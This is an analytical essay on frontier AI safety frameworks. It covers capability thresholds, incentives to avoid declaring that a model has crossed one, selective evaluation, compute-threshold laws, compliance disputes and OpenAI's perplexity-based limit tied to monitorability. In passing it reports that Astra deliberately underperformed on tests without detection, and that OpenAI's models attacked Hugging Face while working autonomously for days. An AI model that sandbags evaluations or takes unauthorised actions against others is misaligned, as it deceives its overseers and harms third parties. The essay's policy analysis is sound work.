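The new system had its first serious test in November 2026, when Anthropic told investors that it had met the redefined AI research threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), a newsletter article credited jointly to Zinner and a bot, traces the wording through three versions of the company's stock market filing. On 26 October, Anthropic said it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold. On 2 November, it said it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November, it said it had determined that the threshold was met, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. Playtech's *Anthropic a declanșat alarma privind inteligența artificială capabilă să se îmbunătățească singură*, relaying a Gizmodo report, gives the same account.

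A day before that filing, the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 had said that the model did not meet the threshold, though the assessment was uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the policy applies when Anthropic "observe[s] or expect[s]" a doubling in the pace of progress. It must also be plausible that automated research accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, and likely that the trend will lead to further acceleration. A forecast is useful because benchmark scores can confirm a doubling only months after the research has sped up. Anthropic acknowledged in the filing that it had recognized a past acceleration only afterwards.

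The evidence had been close to the threshold since the summer. In the public version of its August Risk Report, Anthropic said that leading indicators showed an acceleration of "less than a factor of 2". METR, which had seen the private version, calculated a factor of 1.97 from its figures. The public wording was accurate, but most readers would not have guessed that the figure was so close to 2. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's conclusion that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration".

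Experts with access disagreed about whether Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. METR thought it plausible that the company had done so by 15 July, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not. Ajeya Cotra of METR, quoted by Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, read her colleagues' later and broader study as showing that it had. Readers cannot settle the question because Anthropic redacted many of the details, including forecasts for future models. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish, quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), accepted that this made METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the causes of the speedup would help other developers go faster.

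Under version 2.2, a model that could dramatically accelerate AI progress would have required security against state-level theft, and Anthropic would have had to pause if it could not provide it. Under the current version, the company must pursue the relevant goals in its Roadmap. Zinner lists these as ambitious security research, systematic alignment tests, better ways to find jailbreaks, and an "eyes on everything" system that records critical development work and uses AI to look for suspicious behaviour by people or models. In October, three weeks before it declared the threshold met, Anthropic announced that it had completed the jailbreak goal.

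These measures are useful, and by then Anthropic had also decided to postpone its next pretraining run. It disclosed that decision on 26 October, when it was still saying that no current model exceeded the threshold, so the formal finding cannot have triggered the delay. Concern about the same acceleration may have contributed to both the finding and the delay.

This case shows the loss of predictability. A reader of version 2.2 could have worked out in advance what would have to happen once Anthropic declared the upper threshold met, though the company might then have changed the rule. After the declaration of 10 November, Anthropic said it was "evaluating the implications" and that further reports would follow.

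## Do thresholds become targets that distort behaviour?

When Anthropic declared its AI research threshold met in November 2026, it had already removed the harshest consequence of doing so. This would be expected under Goodhart's law, though it may be a coincidence. The law holds that a measure tends to become a worse measure once people use it as a target. It comes from the British economist Charles Goodhart, who was writing in the 1970s about attempts to manage the economy by controlling the money supply.

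A framework can distort behaviour in two ways. First, staff may treat the required safeguards as a target and concentrate on whatever the standard specifies. This can do a lot of good even if some of the effort is misdirected. Second, declaring that a model has crossed a threshold is expensive, which can bias the company towards finding that it hasn't. This is more serious, because a developer that wrongly finds a model below the threshold may never apply the safeguards at all.

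Most of the evidence from inside a company comes from Holden Karnofsky, who began working full-time on Anthropic's policy in January 2025. He started pushing for what became version 3.0 a month later, so his account is partly an argument for it.

### Safeguards as a target

Karnofsky believes that Anthropic's models resist jailbreaks on a few dangerous topics better than they would have without something very much like its policy. The company's researchers prioritized Constitutional Classifiers largely because the policy put pressure on them to stop jailbreaks. Anthropic trains these classifiers on examples generated from a set of written rules, or constitution, and launched them with Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3.

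Inventing the classifiers was only part of the work. Engineers had to build them into the systems that serve customers and keep them cheap to run. Other staff had to handle complaints about blocked requests and decide who got exemptions. Companies that offer Claude on their own platforms had to run the same protections. The people involved answered to different managers, had other priorities and disagreed about what was dangerous. Karnofsky thinks that without a public standard, only some of them would have worked on the problem, and the result would have been weak.

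Writing about the safeguards also affected later decisions. In May 2025, Anthropic published a report explaining why it believed it met the ASL-3 standard, and it later said that producing the report had improved its understanding of the risks. According to Karnofsky, when someone proposes to change how a classifier works or to grant an exemption, colleagues often point out that they will have to explain the change in the next update. This discourages weakening the protections but doesn't forbid it.

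Karnofsky is unsure whether this work was worth the effort. He does not think weapons made by novices are among the most extreme dangers from AI, and he concedes that the researchers might have done something more valuable instead. His account is therefore good evidence that a threshold can direct a company's effort, but weaker evidence that it directs that effort well.

The results for security were more mixed. Karnofsky credits the ASL-3 standard with prompting a concerted push across Anthropic and helping it build security capacity faster. But much of the work went into a few measures, especially limits on how fast data can leave the systems that hold the model weights. He considers those limits a reasonable bet, though he is less sure that Anthropic should have concentrated on protecting weights. An intruder who tampers with training data, for example, can do harm without copying them.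 He also worries that Anthropic neglected many small, dull improvements that would have helped against several kinds of attack at once.

Staff also disagreed about what the standard required. Some thought it required protecting the weights even from technically sophisticated employees with authorised access, which Karnofsky considers unrealistic in the time they had. Others thought it excluded such insiders, in which case Anthropic would probably have met it without the data limits. Anthropic adopted the easier reading in version 2.2 of its policy, eight days before Opus 4 came out.

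This experience led Karnofsky to prefer goals that are ambitious but achievable. He says, for example, that he would run five kilometres faster if he tried to beat his own record than if he tried to beat the world record. He warns that people who have to meet a requirement they think is unreasonable may work hard to satisfy its wording and forget its purpose.

### The cost of declaring a crossing

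Preparing for ASL-4 and ASL-5 went differently. The policy never described these levels in much detail, but Karnofsky says people generally understood that if a model reached CBRN-4 or AI R&D-5, Anthropic would have to protect its weights from state-backed programmes, and perhaps make its models resist jailbreaks by them too. The company's leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching these thresholds within two years. Karnofsky thought Anthropic could not be ready that soon without a long pause or something close to it.

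The urgency of the ASL-3 work disappeared. As Karnofsky describes it, Anthropic could pursue long shots that would probably waste a lot of effort, or improve security gradually and hope that the requirements would not apply soon. Staff knew that declaring a model over either threshold could be extremely damaging to the company, and Karnofsky thought it would do the public little good. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models lacked the relevant capabilities and that safeguards were on track to be strong enough. He does not think Anthropic made unreasonable decisions, but he wanted to remove the pressure.

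This admission is more believable because it is awkward for a senior employee to make. But it also supports the case for dropping the promise to pause, and Karnofsky had other reasons to oppose that promise. Williams and Freund list the same incentive among Anthropic's justifications for version 3.0 and note that it could have led to a misleading picture of the risk. They offer no separate evidence that it changed a finding, and no public record shows that anyone at Anthropic altered one.

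A simple calculation shows why a developer faces more pressure not to declare that its model has crossed a threshold when declaring it has larger consequences. Suppose the developer thinks there is a probability *p* that the model has crossed. Declaring a crossing costs the company *C*, in delays and extra safeguards. If it does not declare one and the model has crossed, it loses *L*, through damage to its reputation, lawsuits or worse. A company that considers only its own costs therefore declares a crossing when its expected loss from not declaring, *p* × *L*, is greater than *C*, or when *p* is greater than *C*/*L*.

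If *L* is $1 billion and *C* is $100 million, *C*/*L* is 1/10, and the company declares a crossing once it is more than 10% confident. If harsher requirements raise *C* to $800 million, *C*/*L* is 8/10, and the company waits until it is more than 80% confident. If a model has a 50% chance of being over the threshold, the company declares a crossing in the first case but not in the second, although the evidence is the same. If *C* is greater than *L*, the company never declares a crossing, however strong the evidence.

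The consequences also change what outsiders can learn from the result. If the ratio is 1/10, "below the threshold" means that the company sees at most a 10% chance of a crossing, but if it is 8/10, the phrase could describe a model that the company thinks has probably crossed. A low ratio makes a declared crossing less informative, because a company that declares one at a 10% chance will often do so for models that are safe.

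The company's loss is usually smaller than society's. Suppose a wrong decision would cost the developer $1 billion and everyone else another $9 billion. Measured against the full $10 billion, a declaration that costs $800 million is worthwhile if the probability of that loss is above 8%. A company that counts only its own $1 billion would wait until the probability reached 80%.

Anthropic's decisions partly fit this pattern. The classifiers were ready for Opus 4, so declaring ASL-3 took little extra work, and the company did so without proof that the model needed it. Nobody had specified the ASL-4 safeguards when Anthropic assessed Opus 4.6, and it found the model below the CBRN-4 threshold despite considerable doubt. By November 2026, crossing the AI research threshold only required the company to pursue goals in its Roadmap, and it declared that threshold met based partly on a forecast.

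However, the evidence also differed between these cases. Opus 4.6 had made errors that spoiled laboratory protocols, while METR had measured an acceleration in Anthropic's research by November. Anthropic also made the November declaration in a stock market filing, which carries legal risks, so *L* had probably risen as well.

OpenAI's handling of Astra does not fit the pattern. The company announced that it could not rule out the Critical level within a day of reaching that conclusion, even though it then had to restrict its own research. The Hugging Face breach had just shown how damaging it could be to underestimate a model, which may have raised *L* enough to explain the decision. Still, a company determined to avoid the label could have kept testing for several more weeks.

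Framework designers face a dilemma over how severe a threshold's consequences should be. A threshold with mild consequences is easy to apply honestly but may not change much. One that could stop a company's main business gives the company a strong reason to prepare, but an equally strong reason to find that its models haven't reached it.

### Choosing among honest results

A company under this kind of pressure can clear a dangerous model without falsifying anything, because different tests of the same model often disagree. Suppose a model is over the threshold, but each of five independent tests has a 30% chance of scoring it under the threshold because of bad luck, weak prompting or a faulty question. The chance that all five score it over is 0.7⁵, or about 17%, so a company that clears a model on any single low score would clear about 83% of such models.

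| Rule for clearing a model | Chance of clearing one that is over the line |
|---|---|
| At least one of five tests scores it under | 83% |
| At least three of five score it under | 16% |
| All five score it under | 0.2% |

Real tests are rarely independent. If testers draw out too little of a model's ability, for instance, all its scores will be too low. In the extreme case where the five tests always agree, every rule in the table clears a dangerous model 30% of the time. The strictest rule also often fails to clear harmless models. If the tests are independent and each has a 30% chance of wrongly scoring a harmless model over the line, that rule clears the model only 17% of the time.

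The most lenient rule is defensible, since a model that lacks one essential skill is below the threshold. But a low score doesn't always mean the skill is missing, so each test a developer adds gives a dangerous model another chance to be cleared by mistake. For example, OpenAI counts a model as below High if it falls short on any of three sets of cyber tests. If each set had the invented 30% error rate, this rule would wrongly clear 66% of High models. OpenAI has not published the actual error rates, which may be much lower.

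Testers can produce the same bias by checking alarming scores for bugs but accepting reassuring ones without question. If a test has a 30% chance of giving a falsely low score, rerunning it only when the model scores above the threshold, and accepting a low score on the second attempt, raises that chance to 51%.

Anthropic did the opposite for Opus 4.6, using the highest score from any of several versions of the model. For Opus 5, it also declined to rely on the most reassuring biology result, from a DNA design test on which the model scored below even the lowest level of concern. These examples count against the idea that Anthropic chose whatever evidence suited it, though outsiders do not know which tests it ran and left out.

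### How car makers respond to cutoffs

Economists have found clear distortion in the car industry, where thousands of products face precise numerical rules. In *Car notches*, Sallee and Slemrod (2012) studied US policies with notches, which are points where a tiny change in behaviour causes a jump in a tax or subsidy. These included the Gas Guzzler Tax on cars that use a lot of fuel and the mandatory fuel-economy label. They found that car makers manipulated their fuel-economy ratings so that cars just qualified for better treatment. For example, the label shows only whole numbers, so raising a car from 24.4 to 24.5 miles per gallon could improve the printed figure from 24 to 25.

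*The Economics of Attribute-Based Regulation* (Ito and Sallee, 2014) found that carmakers in Japan manipulated a different quantity, the weight of their cars. The government's fuel-economy requirement fell in steps as weight increased. If a car just below 1,500 kg had to travel 15 km on a litre of fuel, for example, and one just above had to travel only 13, adding some weight might be cheaper than improving the engine.

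To measure the effect, Ito and Sallee looked for bunching, which means more cars just past each step than a smooth distribution would predict. They estimated that manufacturers had made 10% of Japanese cars heavier in response to the rule, by an average of 110 kg. Heavier cars burn more fuel and are more dangerous to other people on the road, so the rule partly defeated its own purpose. By their rough estimate, the extra weight cost society about $1 billion a year.

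Companies do not always respond to a cutoff in this way. Ito and Sallee cite Sneeringer and Key (2011), who found evidence that livestock farms shrank to stay under a size limit. They also cite Becker and Henderson (2000), who studied US Clean Air Act rules that exempt small firms. That study found that firms moved to counties where the restrictions did not apply, but it found no evidence that firms manipulated their size. A lack of bunching can therefore mean that companies avoided the rule in another way.

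### Looking for the same signs in AI

There is no comparable published evidence that AI developers distort their models or tests to stay below either the capability thresholds in their frameworks or the compute thresholds in law. This is only slightly reassuring, because the available data could hardly reveal such distortion.

Manipulated scores should cluster just under a cutoff, but this is hard to detect because few capability thresholds have a numerical cutoff and few models score close to any one of them. If ten models scored close to a cutoff and each were equally likely to land on either side, about five would land below it by chance. By the usual statistical conventions, at least nine of the ten would have to land below it to count as evidence of clustering. Researchers studying cars can detect much subtler patterns because they have data on many more cars.

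METR's figure of 1.97 for the acceleration in Anthropic's research comes closest to looking suspicious, because it is just short of the doubling that the threshold required. But a single value cannot show that scores cluster below thresholds, and a quantity that rises steadily towards 2 has to pass 1.97. Anthropic also later declared the threshold met. It would be more worrying if several companies reported figures just below their thresholds and those figures stayed there for a year.

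Compute thresholds are better suited to this kind of study because they are numbers that apply to many developers. European rules set the cutoff at 10^25 operations and Californian rules at 10^26. If developers were avoiding these cutoffs, we would expect to see unusually many models just below each one and unusually few just above, a pattern that was absent before the rules existed.

However, many companies do not publish how much compute they use, and outside estimates are rough. If an estimate of 0.9 × 10^25 could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction, the true figure might be from 0.45 × 10^25 to 1.8 × 10^25, and outsiders could not tell which side of the European cutoff of 10^25 the model was on. The leading companies' largest models are well past the cutoff, so these companies have little to gain by avoiding it. A smaller company with a model near the cutoff would have more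 reason to stop training early, though it might also stop because it had run out of money.

Another sign would be a developer changing its tests or definitions as a model approached a threshold. Anthropic, for example, reworded its threshold for novel weapons a month before finding Mythos 5 below it, and abandoned AI R&D-4 when its models were close to it. But developers also have to replace tests that no longer work. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, a review of eight developers by the research organisation Epoch AI, found that public benchmarks were the most common biological tests and that they saturated quickly. A developer can make an honest replacement easier to recognise by continuing to publish results from the old tests, as Anthropic does for AI research.

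Developers could also remove an ability only in the areas the tests cover. Suppose a company deletes documents about a few well-known pathogens from its training data. If the model then scores 40% on the standard virology test but 70% on new questions of equal difficulty, the company has mostly lowered the test score, not the model's ability. If both scores fall to 40%, it has probably made the model less dangerous. Nobody has published a comparison showing that a developer did this deliberately.

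A model could also produce a misleading gap by itself, since Astra was able to underperform deliberately without being detected. An unexpectedly low score therefore does not show whether the cause was the developer's choices, the model's behaviour or an ordinary flaw in the test.

### Reducing the pressure

Precautionary activation requires a developer to act on weaker evidence. Suppose testers think there is a 40% chance that a model has crossed a threshold. If the policy requires safeguards only above 80%, the company can report the testers' estimate and continue without them. If the policy requires safeguards above 10%, the company can avoid them only by claiming that the probability is 10% or lower. That claim is harder to defend, especially if the testers have written down their estimate.

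The same rule gives less protection when the safeguards do not exist yet, as with Opus 4.6. Crossing the threshold then has burdensome consequences, which can also influence the company's judgement about whether it can rule out that the model has crossed it.

A safety margin requires developers to act before a model reaches the danger point, so companies that aim just below the cutoff are still reasonably safe. The margin also reduces the effect of unreliable tests. Suppose the danger point is 100 points on a test, and a model exactly at that point gets scores that follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of ten points. The model would score below a cutoff of 100 half the time, but below a cutoff of 80 only about 2% of the time. Even if one score below the cutoff in five attempts is enough to clear the model, lowering the cutoff from 100 to 80 reduces the chance of wrongly clearing it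 from 97% to 11%.

A margin is useful only if developers know roughly where the danger begins, and Anthropic dropped its sixfold margin in 2024 because it did not know this precisely enough. A wide margin also means applying safeguards to many harmless models. People inside the company may then see the requirement as unreasonable, and Karnofsky thinks this is when they start looking for ways around it.

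The car studies suggest making the consequences more gradual. If crossing a single threshold costs $800 million, a company just over it can save the full amount by lowering its score by one point. Moving down one step would save only $40 million if the requirements increased in 20 equal steps instead. This would weaken the incentive to manipulate the score at any one point, but it might make manipulation harder to detect. US fuel-economy targets fall smoothly as cars get larger, which still rewards manufacturers for building larger cars but gives them no single cutoff to cluster at.

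Outside testers can raise the expected cost of wrongly clearing a model. In the earlier calculation, a company that did this lost $1 billion. If it lost the money only when someone discovered the mistake, and the chance of discovery was one in five, the expected loss would be $200 million. For a $100 million declaration to be worthwhile, the company would then need to be 50% confident, instead of 10%, that the model had crossed the threshold. An independent tester that would almost certainly catch the mistake brings that figure back towards 10%. Testers can also keep their questions secret, so that a developer cannot train a model to do badly on those questions alone.

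Karnofsky supports outside review but explains why Anthropic has been slow to make it compulsory. A reviewer sees confidential information, so the company may struggle to answer an unfair criticism in public. Many Anthropic employees have friends in AI safety organisations and could become major donors to them, which might compromise the most knowledgeable reviewers. He thinks government agencies are unlikely to want to comment publicly on a particular company's practices. Williams and Freund accept that there may be no well-established organisations for the job, but reply that Anthropic could help create them by committing to work with them.

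Anthropic tried to use its Risk Reports to separate findings about risk from their consequences. Karnofsky expected this to make honesty easier, and the first results partly support him. Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in August 2026 and declared a threshold met in November.

But the public version of the August report left out how close the acceleration was to a doubling, even though no pause depended on that figure. Anthropic still had investors, regulators and rivals to consider, so removing a formal penalty does not remove a company's other reasons to withhold information.

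A developer could let an independent panel, rather than its own executives, decide whether a model had crossed a threshold, while remaining bound to apply the safeguards it had promised. Because the panel would not bear the cost of a delay, it would have less reason to demand extra proof of a crossing. It would need secure funding and full access to the tests.

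## Can law or shared standards make thresholds binding?

An independent panel could apply a developer's threshold only if the framework described the threshold and the response to it clearly enough for an outsider to use. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) of SaferAI graded twelve developers on how much their frameworks commit them to. They scored each framework on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They published their reasoning and supporting passages for all 780 scores, so a company that disagrees can show where they misread its framework.

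Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. Stelling and colleagues calculated that a company would score 54%, three times the median, if it copied the best practice among the twelve companies on each of the 65 criteria. At least one company has already adopted each of these practices, so it would be hard to argue that any one of them is impossible.

The gap is widest in governance, which covers who makes decisions and who checks them. The median company scores 20% there, but one that copied the best practices would score 75%. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audits. In risk analysis, a company that copied the best practices would still score only 39%, perhaps because companies can borrow governance methods from older industries but have to invent ways of estimating AI risk.

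Vague wording is a large part of the problem. For major steps such as pausing development, most frameworks use phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate", and it is often unclear who makes the final decision. A company that promises only to consider a pause can keep that promise without pausing. Stelling and colleagues conclude that outsiders have trouble predicting what a company will do, judging whether its plans are adequate, and telling afterwards whether it kept its word.

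These grades are for companies' documents, and a company's conduct can be better or worse than its document suggests. For example, Anthropic postponed a training run in 2026 without having promised to. Another criterion in the grading standard is that each company state the probability and severity of the harm it will accept. All twelve companies scored below 25% on this, but nobody can yet estimate those probabilities well, so the low scores partly reflect the state of the science. One of the graders, Siméon Campos, also helped write the standard.

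### What the laws add

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. It also forbids misleading statements about compliance (Nolan 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). The framework must address catastrophic risks, defined as incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in damage. The developer still decides which capabilities count as dangerous and how to respond to them. It can therefore break the law by ignoring its own threshold, but it is free to change that threshold beforehand.

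Outsiders may also never learn that a company has ignored a threshold. Legislators removed mandatory outside audits from California's SB 53 shortly before it passed. Transformer's *SB 53 might actually pass* noted at the time that catching a violation would depend almost entirely on an insider speaking up. The bill protected whistleblowers and required companies to report security incidents within 15 days, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic supports California's AI law*.

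The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, and Stelling and colleagues say the law is unclear about what counts as a violation. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, argues that such a fine does little to deter companies of this size. She put Anthropic's revenue in early 2026 at nearly $20 billion a year, or about $1 million every 26 minutes. In the earlier example, a company stood to lose $1 billion by wrongly clearing a model and $800 million by declaring a crossing, so it waited to declare one until it was 80% confident that the model had crossed the threshold. If wrongly clearing the model were also sure to bring a $1 million fine, the company would wait until it was 79.9% confident.

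The European Union's AI Act places duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose systemic risks. Companies can show that they comply by signing a Code of Practice and sending their frameworks to the EU's AI Office. The Code is more specific than California's law about what a framework must contain. Signatories have to define risk tiers and the criteria for deciding whether a risk is acceptable, so they can't leave thresholds out, but they write the tiers themselves. The European Commission has been able to enforce the Act's duties since August 2026, and it can require a company to restrict or withdraw a model.

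New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 and, like SB 53, makes companies publish frameworks and follow them. Illinois will require audits from 2028, which could supply the outside check that California's legislators removed. But Gallagher points out that an auditor who checks a company against an undemanding framework will probably find that it complies.

| Law | Training compute above which a model is covered | Who writes the capability thresholds | Can officials stop a release? |
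|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | 10^26 operations | The developer | The law requires no approval beforehand and relies on fines |
| EU AI Act, with the Code of Practice | 10^25 operations, by presumption | The developer, as risk tiers | Yes, the Commission can require a company to restrict or withdraw a model |
| New York, RAISE Act | 10^26 operations | The developer | The law requires no approval beforehand and relies on fines |

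These laws use compute as a first filter, much as the Frontier Model Forum recommended. A model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations would fall under the European rules but not California's or New York's.

The US government has already shut off access to AI models through a different kind of law, export controls. On 12 June 2026, these controls forced Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models. The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*. The suspension lasted longer than either of OpenAI's training pauses that year and did not depend on a threshold in any company's framework.

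### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public dispute under SB 53 began within days of OpenAI's release of GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework and therefore the law. OpenAI had treated the model as High in cybersecurity. The group said this required safeguards against misalignment, such as a model deceiving its developers or hiding what it can do, and that OpenAI did not appear to have them.

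OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. It called the framework's wording ambiguous and kept to the reading in its system card, under which the model also had to be able to work independently for long periods (long-range autonomy). GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown this ability in the available tests, and OpenAI's own experts agreed that the model lacked it.

Even on that reading, the answer depends on an ability that OpenAI could not reliably test for. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI could not show the model lacked this ability, since an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already led the world on tests of completing tasks independently. It added that a company should clarify its own unclear rule before a release.

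Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, said the wording did not look ambiguous to him. Gallagher, whose article gives the Midas Project's side, reports that Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler reached the same conclusion. She also notes that OpenAI wrote in the system card's introduction that it was activating the safeguards associated with High, but acknowledged much later in the document that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard.

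OpenAI's critics have the better argument about timing. If the company had amended the disputed sentence in its plan before the launch, it could have released the same model with the same protections and given the Midas Project much less to complain about. Tyler Johnston, the group's founder, called the possible violation "especially embarrassing" because the law requires so little. The dispute was about whether OpenAI had followed its plan, but SB 53 gives little protection because it would have allowed a weaker plan.

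California's attorney general would not confirm or deny an investigation, and no outcome of the complaint is publicly known. Gallagher observes that there is no independent body to settle such a dispute before a developer releases a model.

The argument resumed in July, after OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face. The models had reportedly worked independently for days, and Johnston asked where the safeguards for long-range autonomy were now. He and other critics thought the models had reached OpenAI's Critical level, according to Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has*. Johnston conceded that the framework left room for doubt because it refers to exploits "of all severity levels", so a strict reader might want to see the model take over the core of an operating system, for example. OpenAI did not answer questions about whether the models had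 met the threshold.

A numerical threshold would settle some of these arguments but not all. In August 2025, xAI adopted a rule against deploying any model that lies more than half the time on a benchmark called MASK. By Gallagher's account, it released Grok Code Fast 1 a week later with a score of 71.9%, explaining that the threshold did not apply to a model designed for coding. The limit was clear, but the company could still dispute which models it covered. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49%, but a single result that close to the cutoff could easily be chance.

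Companies can also disagree with critics about when a test is due. In its framework, Google promises a new evaluation after a material increase in performance. In February 2026, an updated version of its Deep Think mode scored 84.6% on a reasoning benchmark, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google told the Midas Project that its evaluations of the older model applied, then said it had also run further safety tests.

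### One framework for the law and another for practice

A law that punishes companies for breaking their promises gives them a reason to promise less. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, to comply with it. Gallagher says this framework is legally binding but vague, because it defines tiers of risk without attaching binding safeguards to them. She says Anthropic's more detailed policy is not legally binding.

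OpenAI also has two documents. In May 2026, it published a Frontier Governance Framework, which requires it to rate each new model from one to three on cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Capital's *OpenAI, acuzată că a încălcat de mai multe ori legea AI*, relaying Fortune, reports that the Midas Project could not find these ratings for GPT-5.6, its preview version or GPT-6 Astra, and accused OpenAI of further violations.

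OpenAI denied this, saying that the Preparedness Framework remained the basis of its approach and that the newer document explained how its practices matched the regulations. This is a reasonable way to avoid duplicate assessments, but the two frameworks cover different dangers. The Midas Project points out that the Preparedness Framework has no separate assessment for loss of control, the danger most people were worried about after Hugging Face. The Critical label in cyber doesn't show how OpenAI rated Astra on loss of control.

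California's case against OpenAI, filed on 16 November, was about Hugging Face. L.A. Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that the state accuses the company of testing models it knew were dangerous, in a flawed environment and without proper oversight. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) describes two claims, one under the state's Unfair Competition Law and one for public nuisance. The state wants the court to order changes to OpenAI's practices, make the company give up profits from the alleged misconduct, and impose a penalty of $2,500 per violation on each defendant.

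OpenAI told the Associated Press that the suit appeared to single it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). No court has ruled on the suit's claims.

If the state wins, a judge could change how OpenAI tests its models, which is more than a fine under SB 53 would do. The state alleges, among other things, that OpenAI misled people about its safety, so a company's published promises may matter in court even when nobody enforces them as thresholds. Transformer wrote in 2025 that published safety policies could help judges and juries decide what counts as reasonable care. That could make companies more careful about what they promise and whether they keep to it.

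### A common minimum

A developer that sets a strict threshold risks losing ground to more lenient competitors, and some frameworks allow a company to relax its safeguards for that reason. A common minimum could reduce this pressure. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, argue that companies can now claim similar commitments while applying very different ones, because outsiders cannot compare them. They propose a minimum threshold with a shared way of measuring it, which would still allow any company to be stricter.

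Anterola and colleagues start from the expected harm from misuse. For each kind of attack, they multiply the number of attempts in a year by the chance that each succeeds and by the damage each success causes. They do this with and without AI, then add up the differences across all kinds of attack. They then adjust the result for how the company releases the model. They set this adjustment at 1 for a model that anyone can use through the developer's servers, lower for one limited to vetted users, and potentially higher for one whose weights people can download.

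Suppose that without AI, criminals attempt some kind of attack 1,000 times a year, 2% of attempts succeed, and each success does $5 million in damage, for a total of $100 million. With a new model offered on the company's servers, they make 1,200 attempts and 3% succeed, for a total of $180 million, so the model adds $80 million a year. If the adjustment is a factor of 0.1 for vetted users and 2 for downloadable weights, the added harm would be $8 million if only vetted users had access and $160 million if the weights were published. Under a common limit of $100 million, the company could offer the model on its servers but could not publish the weights. A threshold based only on capability would treat all three releases alike.

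Anterola and colleagues found that this method works better for some dangers than for others. They judge that OpenAI's High cyber threshold and Google DeepMind's only cyber threshold describe roughly the same harm, so a common minimum for cyber looks feasible. Neither Google DeepMind nor Anthropic has an equivalent of OpenAI's Critical level. For biology, they found the evidence too limited to support any numerical threshold. For automated AI research, they propose a threshold based on the pace of progress, which they say covers all three companies' wording. Someone would still have to measure that pace, and METR's disagreement with Anthropic's public report shows how hard it is for outsiders to check such measurements.

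The cyber calculation also depends on which estimate of existing losses it starts from. One recent estimate puts the worldwide cost of cybercrime at about $500 billion a year, with a plausible range of $100 billion to $1 trillion. Victims reported losses of only $16.6 billion to the FBI in 2024. A model that increased losses by 1% would add $5 billion under the $500 billion estimate, but $166 million under the FBI figure. Only the $5 billion increase exceeds the $1 billion threshold in California's law, and the comparison is loose because the law counts the damage from a single incident.

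Anterola and colleagues chose most of the other inputs themselves as illustrations, and they say the evidence is weakest on how much restricted access reduces harm. The paper is therefore more useful as a procedure for a future regulator than as a proposal for where to set the limit. The regulator would need the power to audit companies and penalise them. Without checks, each company would be unsure whether its rivals were observing the shared limit, much as they are unsure of each other now.

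### Perplexity as a shared limit

OpenAI also wants a common limit, but on general capability. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published on 22 November, Jakub Pachocki disclosed how well the company's models predict text. A model assigns a probability to each possible next token, and its log-perplexity is low if it gave high probabilities to the tokens that did come next. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91, and the company's latest models below 0.8. A model at about 0.76 began producing what Pachocki calls groundbreaking results in mathematics.

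If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, a score of 0.99 means that the model typically gave the right token a probability of 37%, and 0.76 means 47%. Pachocki expects more transformative abilities to appear between 0.70 and 0.68, where that probability is about 50%. He does not know what those abilities will be.

He proposes that developers agree on a first limit and not cross it until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. On 30 November, OpenAI repeated the idea as company policy and said the conditions for passing the first limit should focus on monitorability, meaning how well people or other systems can keep track of what a model is doing. Its reason was that models have become harder to monitor as they have become more capable, which its own tests of Astra had shown.

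This would be an if-then commitment for the whole industry. Suppose the limit were 0.70, and a company could cross it only if its monitors caught 99% of deliberate sabotage attempts in a test. A company with a model at 0.72 and monitors that catch 90% could keep selling the model and train a slightly better one, but it could not go below 0.70 until its monitors caught 99%.

Perplexity has an advantage over compute as a basis for such a limit because it reflects gains from better training methods, which a compute limit misses. It may also give some warning of abilities nobody has thought to test for.

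Perplexity's best-known weakness is that it misses most of what developers do after pretraining. Reasoning step by step makes a model much more capable without improving its perplexity score. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reads OpenAI's chart as showing little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later and which OpenAI treated as High in biology. On that reading, a limit set just beyond GPT-4's score would have allowed the whole development of reasoning models, including the first ones that OpenAI thought might help a novice make a weapon. OpenAI wants to use perplexity alongside other evaluations, which would have to detect capability gains made after pretraining.

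Scores are also hard to compare between companies, partly because each company splits text into tokens differently. If one model's tokens average four bytes and another's average five, scores of 0.8 and 1.0 mean the models predict equally well, though the second looks worse. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI division, suggested dividing by bytes to solve this. Companies would also need to test on the same text. OpenAI measured its models on its own internal code, so outsiders can't verify the figures, as InfoCom noted.

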